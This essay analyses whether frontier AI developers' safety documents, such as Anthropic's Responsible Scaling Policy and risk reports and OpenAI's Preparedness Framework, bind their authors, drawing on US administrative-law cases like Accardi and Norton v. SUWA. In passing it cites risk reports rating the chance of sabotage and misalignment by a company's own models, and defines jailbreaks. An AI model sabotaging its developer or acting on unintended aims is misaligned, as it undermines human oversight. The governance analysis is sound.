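# When frontier AI safety documents bind the companies that publish them

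## What the documents say and what it takes to bind their author

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish safety documents describing what they tested, what they found, which safeguards they put in place and what they intend to do as models grow more capable. This practice began voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its safety statements.

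Lawyers reading these documents have to distinguish descriptive disclosures from binding commitments. A descriptive disclosure states what a company has done, found or currently does. It can be true or false, but it is not a promise. A binding commitment is a statement about future conduct that an identifiable person or body can enforce, with a remedy if the company breaks it. Disclosures and apparent commitments often appear in the same paragraph, and their grammar does not reliably distinguish them.

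### The documents

The model card is the oldest format. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, limits and test results. The developer writes the card and normally publishes it when the model comes out, for people deciding whether and how to use the model. Google still uses the format, and its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers the model's inputs and outputs, training data, benchmark scores and known limitations in a few pages.

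A system card is usually much longer, and it also covers the filters, access rules and monitoring around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that use the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. A card about the model alone would leave out these differences. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and customers, outside researchers and regulators read it.

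A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company tests for and what the company will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. It stays in place across many releases, until the company revises it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI writes that it wants the public, governments and other companies to be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy", which would make it harder for the company to argue later that nobody should have relied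 on the framework. The nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with such a framework in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Risk reports are newer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February was the first under the current form of the RSP. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, whatever its release schedule, and assesses its activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. The board and at least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Each report gives an overall verdict on each danger, which can change from one report to the next. In February Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its own models at "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing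 recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August also covers Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release, so customers would never see a system card for it.

Statutes now require companies to write a further kind of framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced its counterpart in May, describing it as an account of how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both companies keep the legal text separate from the voluntary one. Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework" and handles legal requirements that differ from it in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond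 current law, to the Preparedness Framework. A promise in the voluntary document may therefore be missing from the document that a statute makes enforceable.

### Five kinds of sentence

Every one of these documents is a mixture, so the useful unit is the sentence.

A report of fact concerns something that has already happened or a finding the company has already made. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. That statement was either true or false when it was published. Other reports are closer to judgments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the company lacks definitive evidence that this coding model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treats it as High because it cannot rule out the possibility.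 A critic could dispute that judgment, but anyone calling the report false would have to address what OpenAI knew.

Companies describe their current practices in the present tense. OpenAI writes in the Preparedness Framework that, before deployment, "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", its automated capability tests. The sentence is accurate as long as the practice lasts, and OpenAI does not state there how long it will last.

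In a forecast, a company says what it expects to happen. In April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the Critical level, it wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". A company breaks no promise if its forecast turns out wrong, but if it never believed the forecast, it may have made a false statement about its state of mind.

Aims are harder to spot, because companies often word them as promises. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. One of them, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), begins "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method". Anthropic aimed, by January 1, 2027, to match or beat the combined findings of the outsiders it pays to look for jailbreaks. The goal is dated and testable, but Anthropic attached "moderate confidence" to it,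 and in the RSP it describes all roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". It met this one in October 2026, nearly three months early. If it had missed, the RSP would have required it only to discuss the failure in a risk report.

The conditional commitment has the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y". For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. People usually mean this kind of sentence when they talk about a company's safety commitments. The forecast quoted above makes this one less solid, because OpenAI expected to rewrite the framework before the condition could come true.

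Many sentences fall between these kinds. OpenAI states its main deployment rule twice in the Preparedness Framework, first as "We won't deploy", which reads as a promise, and two pages later as "We do not deploy", which reads as a habit. Anthropic combines description and commitment more deliberately in the RSP. Where a risk report describes safeguards, the company undertakes to keep its practice in line with the description or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This turns the description into a commitment, but Anthropic can drop a safeguard and still comply if it reports the change. It adds, in weaker terms, that it "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. Companies also differ in how firmly they commit. Among the passages that METR collected, Meta writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical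 threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI refers to thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

### What an enforceable obligation needs

An obligation is enforceable only if someone owes it, its content is definite enough to test, someone is entitled to enforce it, and a forum can hear the claim and award a remedy. One of the firmest sentences in the RSP, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", is a good test case. "This" refers to a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

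Anthropic clearly owes the delay, if anyone does. The sentence would not bind Anthropic if it had a different subject, as some sentences elsewhere in the RSP do. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic writes that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" for safety. "A frontier developer" does not name any particular company, and Anthropic states outright that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

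The sentence's content would be hard to enforce. A court would have to decide what counts as "clear evidence" about rivals' secret projects, how strong a "strong argument" is, and how much delay was "needed". The duty also depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, since it ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The first version of the policy had a plainer rule, which required evaluations at three-month intervals and could be checked against a calendar. Anthropic's policy page includes an October 2024 list of the times the company fell short of the letter of that version, and one entry is that its most recent evaluations at the time finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

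Precise commitments also have drawbacks. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules with broad principles as ways to regulate frontier AI. They find specific rules easier to enforce, but quicker to go out of date and more likely to produce box-ticking. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. After the late evaluations, it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months because it said rushed tests were worse tests, and it has since given up fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid". Both changes may well be sound safety decisions, but they leave outsiders with less to test.

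Even if the delay sentence were precise, no one would be entitled to enforce it. Anthropic has a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interpret the policy. Employees may report suspected breaches, anonymously if they like, and are promised protection from retaliation. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. These are real checks, but neither an employee who reports a breach nor the reviewer can compel the company to act on it, and customers and the public have no role.

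Anthropic also handles reports internally. They go to the Officer, to an executive outside the Officer's reporting line or, if they concern the Officer's own conduct, to a board member. Anthropic names no court, arbitrator or regulator to hear them.

As a remedy, Anthropic commits to "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the same phrase. An outsider could not rely on that phrase to seek damages or a court order. In any case, it is hard to see what damages a member of the public could prove if a company trained a model a year too early and nothing went wrong.

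The companies can also amend their documents. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always been able to revise the RSP, though people could easily get the impression that it had committed itself irrevocably. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when the person making it may withdraw it at will. Anthropic must publish a changed policy by the day it takes effect, so it may not secretly rewrite the text after a breach, though it may still change the policy the day before.

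### How published words come to bind

None of this settles the matter, because the law can supply from outside what the author left out. There are six main routes.

- In contract, a statement binds if it forms part of a bargain, for instance because a customer's agreement incorporates it, and the other party can then sue.
- Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a clear promise without any bargain if someone reasonably relied on it to their cost.
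- Deception law lets a regulator or a state attorney general, and sometimes a consumer, act against a statement or omission likely to mislead people about something that matters to them.
- In negligence, a person whom a product has injured can point to the company's own policy as evidence of the care it knew to be reasonable.
- A statute can turn publication into a duty, as SB 53 does by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" a framework.
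- A company can sign an agreement with a regulator, often to settle a case, and face penalties if it breaks the terms.

Different kinds of statement suit different legal routes. A false report of fact can fall under deception law, which doesn't require a promise. Stated aims mostly escape liability, because courts treat praise and aspiration as puffery when they are too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A conditional commitment is the best candidate for contract or estoppel, but the person suing would have to show a bargain or reliance, and few members of the public have made decisions based on a capability threshold. A statute avoids that difficulty by naming the enforcer in advance. The voluntary documents have influenced legislation more than their legal status would suggest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces SB 53, New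 York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to companies' existing frameworks.

### Why administrative law is a useful comparison

Few court decisions concern AI companies' safety documents, but many concern public agencies' formal rules, guidance, plans and manuals, and assurances from individual officials. When people have planned around these texts and the agency changes course, a judge has to decide whether it was free to do so. Courts have long asked the questions that the RSP and the Preparedness Framework now raise: whether the author wrote "will" or "may", whether it reserved the right to depart from the text, whether it treated the text as binding in practice, and whether anyone reasonably relied on it. Judges have also had to consider the worry that an institution held to every word it publishes will publish less, or more vaguely. That worry is at least as strong for companies,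 since they can often stop publishing altogether.

The duties that administrative law places on agencies do not carry over to companies. Administrative law governs bodies that use public power, often over people who cannot take their business elsewhere. In the United States its sources include the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and the constitutional guarantee of due process, while in England judges developed much of it. Anthropic and OpenAI hold no such power. Someone who thinks a model launch departed from the company's policy cannot ask a court to review the launch as it would review an agency's refusal of a licence, and needs one of the six routes instead. The agency cases are therefore evidence of how judges read a published text, but much weaker evidence of what a company owes. In one respect they understate a company's exposure, because American courts are very reluctant to apply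 estoppel against the government. Their reasons concern public money and the separation of powers, which a private company cannot invoke.

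## When a US agency must follow its own published rules

American courts will require a federal agency to follow its own rules, even those it had no obligation to write. Lawyers call this the Accardi doctrine, after Joseph Accardi, an Italian who entered the United States from Canada without a visa in 1932. The doctrine is the closest parallel in American public law to the claim that a company must follow its own safety framework, so it matters why Accardi won and why people with similar complaints lost in later cases.

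### The Attorney General and his board

Accardi did not dispute that the government could deport him, but he asked for an exception. Under a 1917 statute, the Attorney General "may" suspend the deportation of a person of good character, for instance if removal would cause serious economic harm to a spouse or child living legally in the country. Under regulations the Attorney General had issued, such requests went first to a hearing officer, then to the Commissioner of Immigration, and then to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members the Attorney General appointed and could dismiss at will. The regulations required the Board to use its own discretion, but they also allowed the Attorney General to intervene openly by directing the Board to send him any case for review.

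In October 1952, while Accardi's request was pending, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". The Board denied the request the following April. Days before Accardi's scheduled departure, his wife went to court. She alleged that the Attorney General had drawn up a confidential list of a hundred people he wanted deported, including her husband, and circulated it to the Board.

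In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), Justice Tom Clark wrote for a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court that the regulations forbade exactly what Accardi alleged. As long as they remained in operation, "the Attorney General denies himself the right to sidestep the Board". The majority did not consider whether Accardi deserved to stay in the country. It gave him a chance to prove his allegation and, if he succeeded, a new hearing before a Board that would disregard the list but might well refuse him again.

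Four justices dissented from even this limited ruling. Robert Jackson, writing for them, compared the suspension of a deportation to a pardon, which nobody has a right to. The Board was part of the Attorney General's own office, and Jackson saw no legal wrong in an official who had "overinfluenced members of his own staff". The majority disagreed because it treated the regulations as having the force of law, so the Attorney General could not dismiss them as office routine.

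Accardi got his hearing and lost. The trial judge heard testimony from the Board's members and the former Attorney General, and found that the Board had decided independently. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the majority accepted that there had been "no list, as such". There had been a well-publicised deportation programme, and only one Board member definitely knew before the decision that it covered Accardi. Hugo Black, dissenting, did not believe that officials whom the Attorney General could fire had been unaware of his wishes, and he objected to settling the case on their testimony about their own states of mind. Anyone who alleges that an institution bypassed its own procedure is likely to face the same difficulty, because most of the witnesses will be people who work for the institution.

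### Rules stricter than the law required

John Service was a diplomat who had spent ten years in China. In 1945 he came under suspicion for giving copies of his reports to a magazine editor, but a grand jury refused to indict him and the State Department cleared him repeatedly. In December 1951 a separate board at the Civil Service Commission found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him because of that finding, and later swore that he had not read the testimony or independently judged the record. Acheson acted under a rider to a spending law that let him dismiss any employee "in his absolute discretion".

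The Department's own regulations gave the Secretary much less discretion. Under the 1949 version, a favourable decision by the Deputy Under Secretary closed a loyalty case, and Service had such a decision. The 1951 version required whoever decided a case to consider the complete file. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Acheson had complied with neither. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that Congress had not required Acheson to accept these limits but that he was free to do so, and that once he had, he could not disregard them "so long as the Regulations remained unchanged".

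Harlan treated what the Department did and told others as evidence of what it had bound itself to do. He gave no weight to the phrase "so far as possible", which qualified the 1949 regulations' promise of protection under the rider and sounds like an escape clause. The Department had handled Service's case under the regulations up to the dismissal. It had sent Service a copy of them with the charges, and it had told Congress that it regarded its power under the rider as subject to procedural limits.

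William Vitarelli had even less legal protection. He worked in education for the Interior Department in the Palau islands, and the Secretary of the Interior could have dismissed him at any time without giving a reason. In 1954 the Secretary dismissed him on national security grounds, which meant that a departmental order on security dismissals applied. At the hearing, the Department called no witnesses. Its security officer asked Vitarelli about Black Mountain Transcendentalism and Consumers Union, and officials asked one of his witnesses whether he was a religious man.

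In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that this dismissal was invalid. Harlan found that officials had asked about much that was not in the charges, that nobody had kept the questions relevant, and that Vitarelli had had no chance to cross-examine an informant whom the security officer named. Felix Frankfurter wrote the doctrine's best-known line: "He that takes the procedural sword shall perish with that sword."

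The justices then split five to four over the effect of a revised dismissal notice. The Department had issued it in 1956, while the lawsuit was under way, giving it the 1954 date and omitting the reason for the dismissal. Frankfurter thought the notice must at least have dismissed Vitarelli from 1956 onwards, since the Secretary clearly wanted to dismiss him. The majority saw it as an attempt to make the lawsuit moot by changing the record, and held that Vitarelli was entitled to his job back. The Secretary could still dismiss him lawfully afterwards.

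### Repealing a rule and ignoring it

These decisions left agencies free to change their rules. The Attorney General could have abolished the Board's independent role, and Acheson could have rewritten the loyalty procedures before he acted. *United States v. Nixon* (1974) is probably the clearest example. President Nixon argued that the courts could not hear a dispute between him and a special prosecutor within his own executive branch. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the Attorney General could in theory revoke the regulation that gave the prosecutor independence, but said it bound the executive branch until he did.

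An agency's duty to obey its own rule matters even if the agency can repeal the rule whenever it likes, because to repeal it the agency has to act in the open and usually has to change the rule for everyone. An official who wants an exception for one awkward case, as the Attorney General allegedly did with Accardi, may not want to abolish the procedure for all the others. If the agency made the rule by inviting public comments on a draft, it normally has to invite comments again before it can repeal it. A later change also does not automatically make an earlier decision valid. Even Frankfurter, who would have given Vitarelli's second notice some effect, agreed that it could not apply retroactively to 1954.

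### Where the doctrine stops

American Farm Lines, a federation of agricultural cooperatives, wanted to carry military freight between nine central states and five western ones. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then licensed road carriers, could grant temporary permission without a hearing for an urgent need that existing carriers could not meet. Its rules required the customer to supply eleven items of information, including the dates on which it had tried other carriers and the names of those that had failed or refused to provide the service. The customer, the Defense Department, left out the dates and gave no complete list of names. The Commission granted permission anyway, and rival carriers sued.

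The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Commission in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). Justice William Douglas wrote that the rules existed mainly to get the Commission the information it needed, whereas the rules in Vitarelli's case had protected an individual against otherwise unlimited discretion. An agency may relax its ordinary procedural rules when justice requires it, and a court will step in only if the person complaining shows "substantial prejudice". The rivals could not show it, because they had been able to file some 156 printed pages of objections even without the missing details.

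William Brennan and two colleagues dissented. They argued that Congress had wanted to protect existing carriers, and that a carrier can hardly answer a complaint about its service without being named. Brennan had a point, because most procedural rules both inform the agency and protect somebody, so the outcome depends heavily on which purpose a judge considers the main one.

*Morton v. Ruiz* (1974) concerned an internal Bureau of Indian Affairs manual that limited general assistance to Indians living "on reservations". Ramon and Anita Ruiz, who were Papago Indians, had left their Arizona reservation in 1940 and settled near a copper mine 15 miles away. When a strike closed the mine in 1967, Ramon applied for assistance, and the Bureau refused because of the manual. A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the couple, chiefly because the Bureau had for years told Congress that its services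 reached people living on or near reservations.

Harry Blackmun also relied on a promise in the same manual. The Bureau had said it would publish its eligibility rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it had never published this one. He wrote that agencies must follow their own procedures where individual rights are at stake, even if those procedures are stricter than the law requires. The Bureau therefore could not use the unpublished limit against the Ruizes. This reasoning gives only limited support for enforcing manuals, because the Administrative Procedure Act required publication anyway and the justices had already concluded that Congress meant to include families like this one.

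*United States v. Caceres* (1979) concerned the remedy when an agency breaks its own rules. Prosecutors accused Alfredo Caceres of bribing a tax agent who was auditing him. The agent had worn a concealed transmitter at their meetings, and the Internal Revenue Service's manual required prior Justice Department approval for that kind of monitoring. The Service had not obtained proper approval for two of the meetings. It claimed an emergency, but the lower courts blamed "government-created scheduling problems". The government conceded the breach, but the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to let prosecutors use the recordings.

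In *United States v. Caceres*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Caceres could not base a due process claim on reliance because the breach had not affected his behavior. The Administrative Procedure Act did not help him either, because it lets courts invalidate an agency's action, whereas he wanted a criminal court to exclude evidence. The Court also counted it against him that the Service had tried in good faith to comply and would have received approval if it had asked sooner. John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, worried that agencies might write fewer rules to restrain their investigators if every breach led courts to exclude evidence. Thurgood Marshall's dissent relied on the decisions since 1945 that let a person under investigation insist that an agency follow rules made for his protection. Marshall thought the ruling would erode respect for law among the officials who administer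 it.

The Supreme Court went further in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). Ann Hansen asked a Social Security field representative whether she qualified for a benefit for mothers. He wrongly told her she did not, and she left without filing the written application that the regulations required. The agency's Claims Manual instructed staff to recommend a written application to anyone unsure whether they qualified, but he had not done so. Hansen learned of the mistake about a year later, applied, and received benefits with twelve months of back payments. She sued for the earlier months and lost. In an unsigned opinion, the Court said the manual was a thirteen-volume handbook for internal use that had no legal force and did not bind the agency. The majority did not want one employee's failure to follow such instructions to prevent the government from enforcing its written-application rule.

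### What a claimant has to show

The Supreme Court did not set out a single test in these cases, but they are reasonably consistent. The type of rule matters most, because courts readily enforce regulations that have the force of law and are much less willing to enforce instructions to staff. A document's title does not settle which type of rule it contains, since the State Department kept the regulations that saved Service in a volume called the *Manual of Regulations and Procedures*. Ruiz and Hansen conflict less sharply than they seem to, because the Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted to use a manual to withhold a benefit that Congress had provided, while Hansen wanted to use one to get around a requirement in a binding regulation.

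What else a claimant must prove depends largely on whom the rule protects. The order on security dismissals protected people in Vitarelli's position, so the justices did not ask him to show that he had relied on it or that he would have kept his job after a fair hearing. The rival carriers had to show harm because they invoked a rule that the majority thought served the Commission. Reliance mattered for Caceres because he had no constitutional or statutory right to the approval procedure and needed another reason why the breach was unfair to him.

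Even when a claimant wins, the court usually just sets the decision aside, and the agency decides again under its own rule, possibly with the same result. Caceres and Hansen both wanted more than a new decision.

### A company that breaks its own framework

Suppose a company's safety framework requires an internal committee to judge each new model independently before release. The chief executive tells the committee what to conclude and launches the model while the framework is still on the company's website. Accardi alleged something close to this, and much of how the judges read the regulations would apply here. A court could ask whether the text was mandatory, which version was in force on the day of the launch, and whether the company normally followed the framework for launches and told legislators that it did. A hedge like "so far as possible" might help the company no more than it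 helped the State Department. Editing the framework after the launch would not change what the company had published before it.

The difference between repealing a rule and ignoring it also applies to companies, but it protects outsiders less. A company can amend its framework one day and launch a model the next without breaking it, whereas an agency might need months of public comment before changing a rule. The company also faces little consequence for the change beyond embarrassment.

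It is also harder to say whom the framework protects. Vitarelli's procedures governed a decision about him, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities protects everybody a little. A company could plausibly describe its testing schedule the way the Commission described its eleven items, as a way of gathering the information it needs. It is hard to imagine anyone showing that Anthropic's late evaluations caused them substantial prejudice.

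The analogy fails because no statute gives a voluntary framework the force of law. That force decided Accardi's case, and the Attorney General's regulations had it because he made them under powers that came from Congress. Without it, Jackson's dissent fairly describes the chief executive's position. The committee is the company's own staff, and overruling it does not in itself violate anyone's legal rights. Frankfurter made a similar comparison in Vitarelli's case, writing that without the security order, the Secretary could dismiss people as freely as a private employer with no collective bargaining contract to restrain it. A private body's duty to follow its own procedure has to come from something like that contract.

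The remedies used against agencies also don't apply to a private company's model launch. Accardi used habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside many other agency decisions. Legislatures can give a company's safety document legal force, as California's did in SB 53.

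## When agency guidance and plans count as binding

Accardi won because the Attorney General's regulations had the force of law. Federal agencies also publish texts that lack that force, such as enforcement policies, guidance documents and long-range plans. These look more like a company's safety framework than the regulations do, and judges have sometimes found that an agency made such a text binding even so.

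### Rules and policy statements

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency making a binding rule, which lawyers call a legislative rule, normally has to announce its proposal, let the public comment and then publish the final text. The agency can penalise people simply for breaking the rule, and they generally cannot defend themselves before the agency by arguing that the policy behind it is wrong. The Act exempts "general statements of policy" from this procedure. These tell the public how an agency plans to use a power it already has, for instance which violations it will pursue or what it wants to see in a permit application.

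Agencies have good reasons to prefer the exempt form. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explained in a 2016 overview that agencies can issue policy statements faster than rules and use them to give scattered staff consistent instructions. Policy statements are also hard to challenge in court. The Act generally lets people sue only over "final" agency action, which must have legal consequences, and a true policy statement has none. Opponents usually have to wait until the agency acts on the policy, perhaps by refusing someone a permit.

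Regulated companies often comply anyway. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, gives several reasons. When perfect compliance is practically impossible, a company may follow even optional guidance to earn a reputation for good faith. It may also decide not to risk challenging the agency's position if the penalties are severe enough, or if the proceedings would cost too much whatever the outcome. An agency can therefore get much of the effect of a rule without following the procedure for making one, and opponents who sue over guidance usually allege that the agency has done this.

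### Tentative intentions

In the early 1970s natural gas ran short in the United States, and pipeline companies had to cut supplies to some customers when demand peaked. They could honour their contracts or send the gas where it was most useful, but some feared the second choice would bring lawsuits. In 1971 the Federal Power Commission told them to file plans for the cuts, and the plans followed very different priorities. On January 8, 1973, without inviting comments, the Commission issued Order No. 467, a "Statement of Policy" that ranked customers by what they used the gas for. Homes and small users came first, and large boilers ranked low, partly because generating power from steam wasted about two-thirds of the gas's heating value and partly because their owners could switch fuels more easily.

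Electricity companies, which stood to lose supplies, challenged the order. They lost in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that handles many disputes about agencies. Judge George MacKinnon compared a policy statement to a press release in which an agency announces its "tentative intentions for the future". The Commission had promised to hear objections both to the policy itself and to its use in particular cases, and it still had to approve each pipeline's plan separately. The electricity companies complained that plans matching the order would take effect almost automatically, leaving customers to prove them unfair. MacKinnon replied that customers could still demand a hearing, at which the pipeline would have to justify its plan.

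Because the Commission had avoided the comment procedure, it would have to defend the policy whenever it applied it, "just as if the policy statement had never been issued". Judges would also defer to the policy less than to a proper rule, since outsiders had had no chance to criticise it beforehand. The electricity companies lost the lawsuit but gained an assurance that the Commission could not later treat Order No. 467 as settled law.

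MacKinnon also thought the public gained from the order. The Commission had no duty to issue it and could have decided the same cases one by one under what he called a "secret policy".

### The FDA's limit on aflatoxin

Some common moulds on corn produce aflatoxins, contaminants that farmers cannot entirely avoid. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion to tell producers how much it would accept. The Community Nutrition Institute, other organisations and private citizens sued because the FDA had set the level without inviting comments. They also objected that the FDA sometimes let producers blend contaminated corn with clean corn to meet the limit.

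In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit asked whether an FDA action level already had a binding effect and whether it genuinely left the agency free to exercise discretion. The FDA called the action level a policy statement. The court gave that label some weight but gave far more to the agency's wording, and noted that the choice between "will" and "may" had been decisive in earlier cases. The FDA's regulations described an action level as defining when food "will be deemed to be adulterated", and the agency wrote in a 1980 publication that it "will take legal action" to remove adulterated products at or above such limits.

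The FDA had also acted as though the limit were binding. It offered producers exemptions, which they wouldn't need if the limit were optional. It told South Carolina's agriculture commissioner that corn above 20 parts per billion shipped outside an approved blending plan would be "subject to condemnation". In a formal notice, it wrote that food over the limit "may not be shipped in interstate commerce".

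To stop a shipment, the FDA would have to prove in court that the corn was adulterated under the statute, and a reading above 20 parts per billion would not be enough. The majority accepted that this counted in the agency's favour, but still concluded that "FDA has bound itself". The FDA's lawyer had conceded that it would be "daunting" to convince a court that the agency could properly prosecute a producer whose corn was below the limit. Producers could therefore rely on the limit, even though the FDA could not prove its case just by showing that corn exceeded it.

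The Institute won, but the ruling gave nobody a right to have the limit enforced. Because the limit was binding, the FDA should have invited comments before setting it. The FDA had not done so, which made the limit invalid. The judges also rejected the complaint about blending, because the FDA had complete discretion over whom to prosecute.

Kenneth Starr, dissenting on the limit, wanted to return to the 1974 approach. He would have asked only whether the FDA could rely in court on a breach of the limit or would have to justify the limit itself. Because the FDA would have to justify it, the limit was not a rule in his view. Starr's test is much easier to apply, but it leaves out the protection that producers already enjoyed. He admitted that action levels came "tantalizingly close" to being rules, and he found the exemptions especially hard to explain away.

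### A disclaimer in the last paragraph

Under a 1992 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, states that issued air pollution permits had to require "periodic monitoring" of emissions where the existing standards called for no regular testing. In September 1998 the EPA went further in 19 pages of guidance signed by two of its officials, telling states to check whether the testing in most existing standards was good enough and to demand more if it was not. Electricity companies and trade associations from the chemical and oil industries sued. They said a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

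In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the EPA pointed to the closing paragraph of its guidance, which described the policies as "intended solely as guidance" and denied that they created enforceable rights. Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit called this paragraph boilerplate because the agency had put it at the end of all its guidance since 1991. He wrote that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase" (a decree of the Russian tsars).

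Randolph also looked at how the EPA and the states used the guidance. He wrote that a document is binding in practice if an agency's field staff must follow it, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if the agency leads people to believe that it will reject permits that do not comply. The EPA admitted that its position on the main question was settled, and nearly every state had complied. Some state officials were insisting on instruments that measured smoke continuously, although the standard required only that a trained observer look at the plume.

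The EPA suggested that the guidance could not be binding because the agency might still change it. Randolph answered that "all laws are subject to change", including the Constitution. The same reasoning would apply to safety frameworks that companies reserve the right to update.

The EPA had also promised in 1992 that if any federal standard required too little monitoring, the agency would amend that standard through a new rulemaking. The 1998 guidance instead gave the states the job of fixing inadequate monitoring requirements. Randolph took the earlier promise as evidence that the guidance had changed the old rule, which the EPA could not do without the formal procedure.

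### "Monitored and closed if warranted"

The Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance wanted to make an agency follow its own document, whereas the plaintiffs in these three cases had tried to get rid of one.

The Bureau of Land Management oversees about 23 million acres in Utah, and off-road vehicles were damaging some of that land. In its 1990 plan for the Henry Mountains, the Bureau said that Factory Butte, an area open to such vehicles, "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Alliance argued that this obliged the Bureau to run an intensive monitoring programme. The Bureau answered that it had monitored the area informally for years. It had started a formal programme by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, but the Alliance still wanted an order to keep it going.

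In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Bureau of Land Management. Courts may "compel agency action unlawfully withheld", but Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this covers only a specific action that the law requires. Another statute required the Bureau to manage land "in accordance with" its plans, which Scalia read mainly as a restraint. A court could set aside an action inconsistent with a plan unless the Bureau had first amended the plan. But a court could not enforce a plan's statement that the Bureau "will" do something, at least "absent clear indication of binding commitment in the terms of the plan".

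Scalia relied largely on the purpose of such plans. Congress had described them as a way to project future use of the land, and the Bureau normally made separate decisions to carry them out. Its plan for another area, San Rafael, ran to over 100 pages, covered 1.5 million acres and scheduled many further plans, some of them years away. Congress had not yet funded this kind of work. The Henry Mountains plan contained no warning about budgets, but Scalia thought one "must reasonably be implied". He also worried that court orders would pull staff away from more urgent projects, and predicted that the Bureau would respond by writing "much vaguer plans".

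Bosse, in *Norton v. SUWA and the Unraveling of Federal Public Land Planning*, describes the monitoring statements as promises, and many ordinary readers would probably agree. Scalia did leave room for a court to compel an action if the plan merely repeated an existing legal duty, or "perhaps" if the plan's own language created a binding commitment. He gave no example of such language, so it is hard to know how explicit an agency would have to be.

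The Alliance also relied on a statutory duty to keep certain areas suitable for protection as wilderness. Scalia agreed that the duty was mandatory, but the Bureau could choose how to meet it. Under a general order to comply, a judge would have had to decide whether the Bureau was doing enough, and so supervise its daily work. A company's promise to keep catastrophic risk low would raise the same problem, however firmly worded.

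### Wording, discretion, conduct and disclaimers

Judges usually look first at the wording. "Will", "must" and "prohibit" suggest a binding text, while "may" and "proposes" suggest a policy statement. Judges then ask how much choice the text leaves to the officials who apply it. An exact figure, such as 20 parts per billion, leaves little. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with a letter in which the Mine Safety and Health Administration gave its officials factors to consider in deciding whether to exempt a mine from certain rules. Judges treated the letter as a policy statement because officials still decided case by case.

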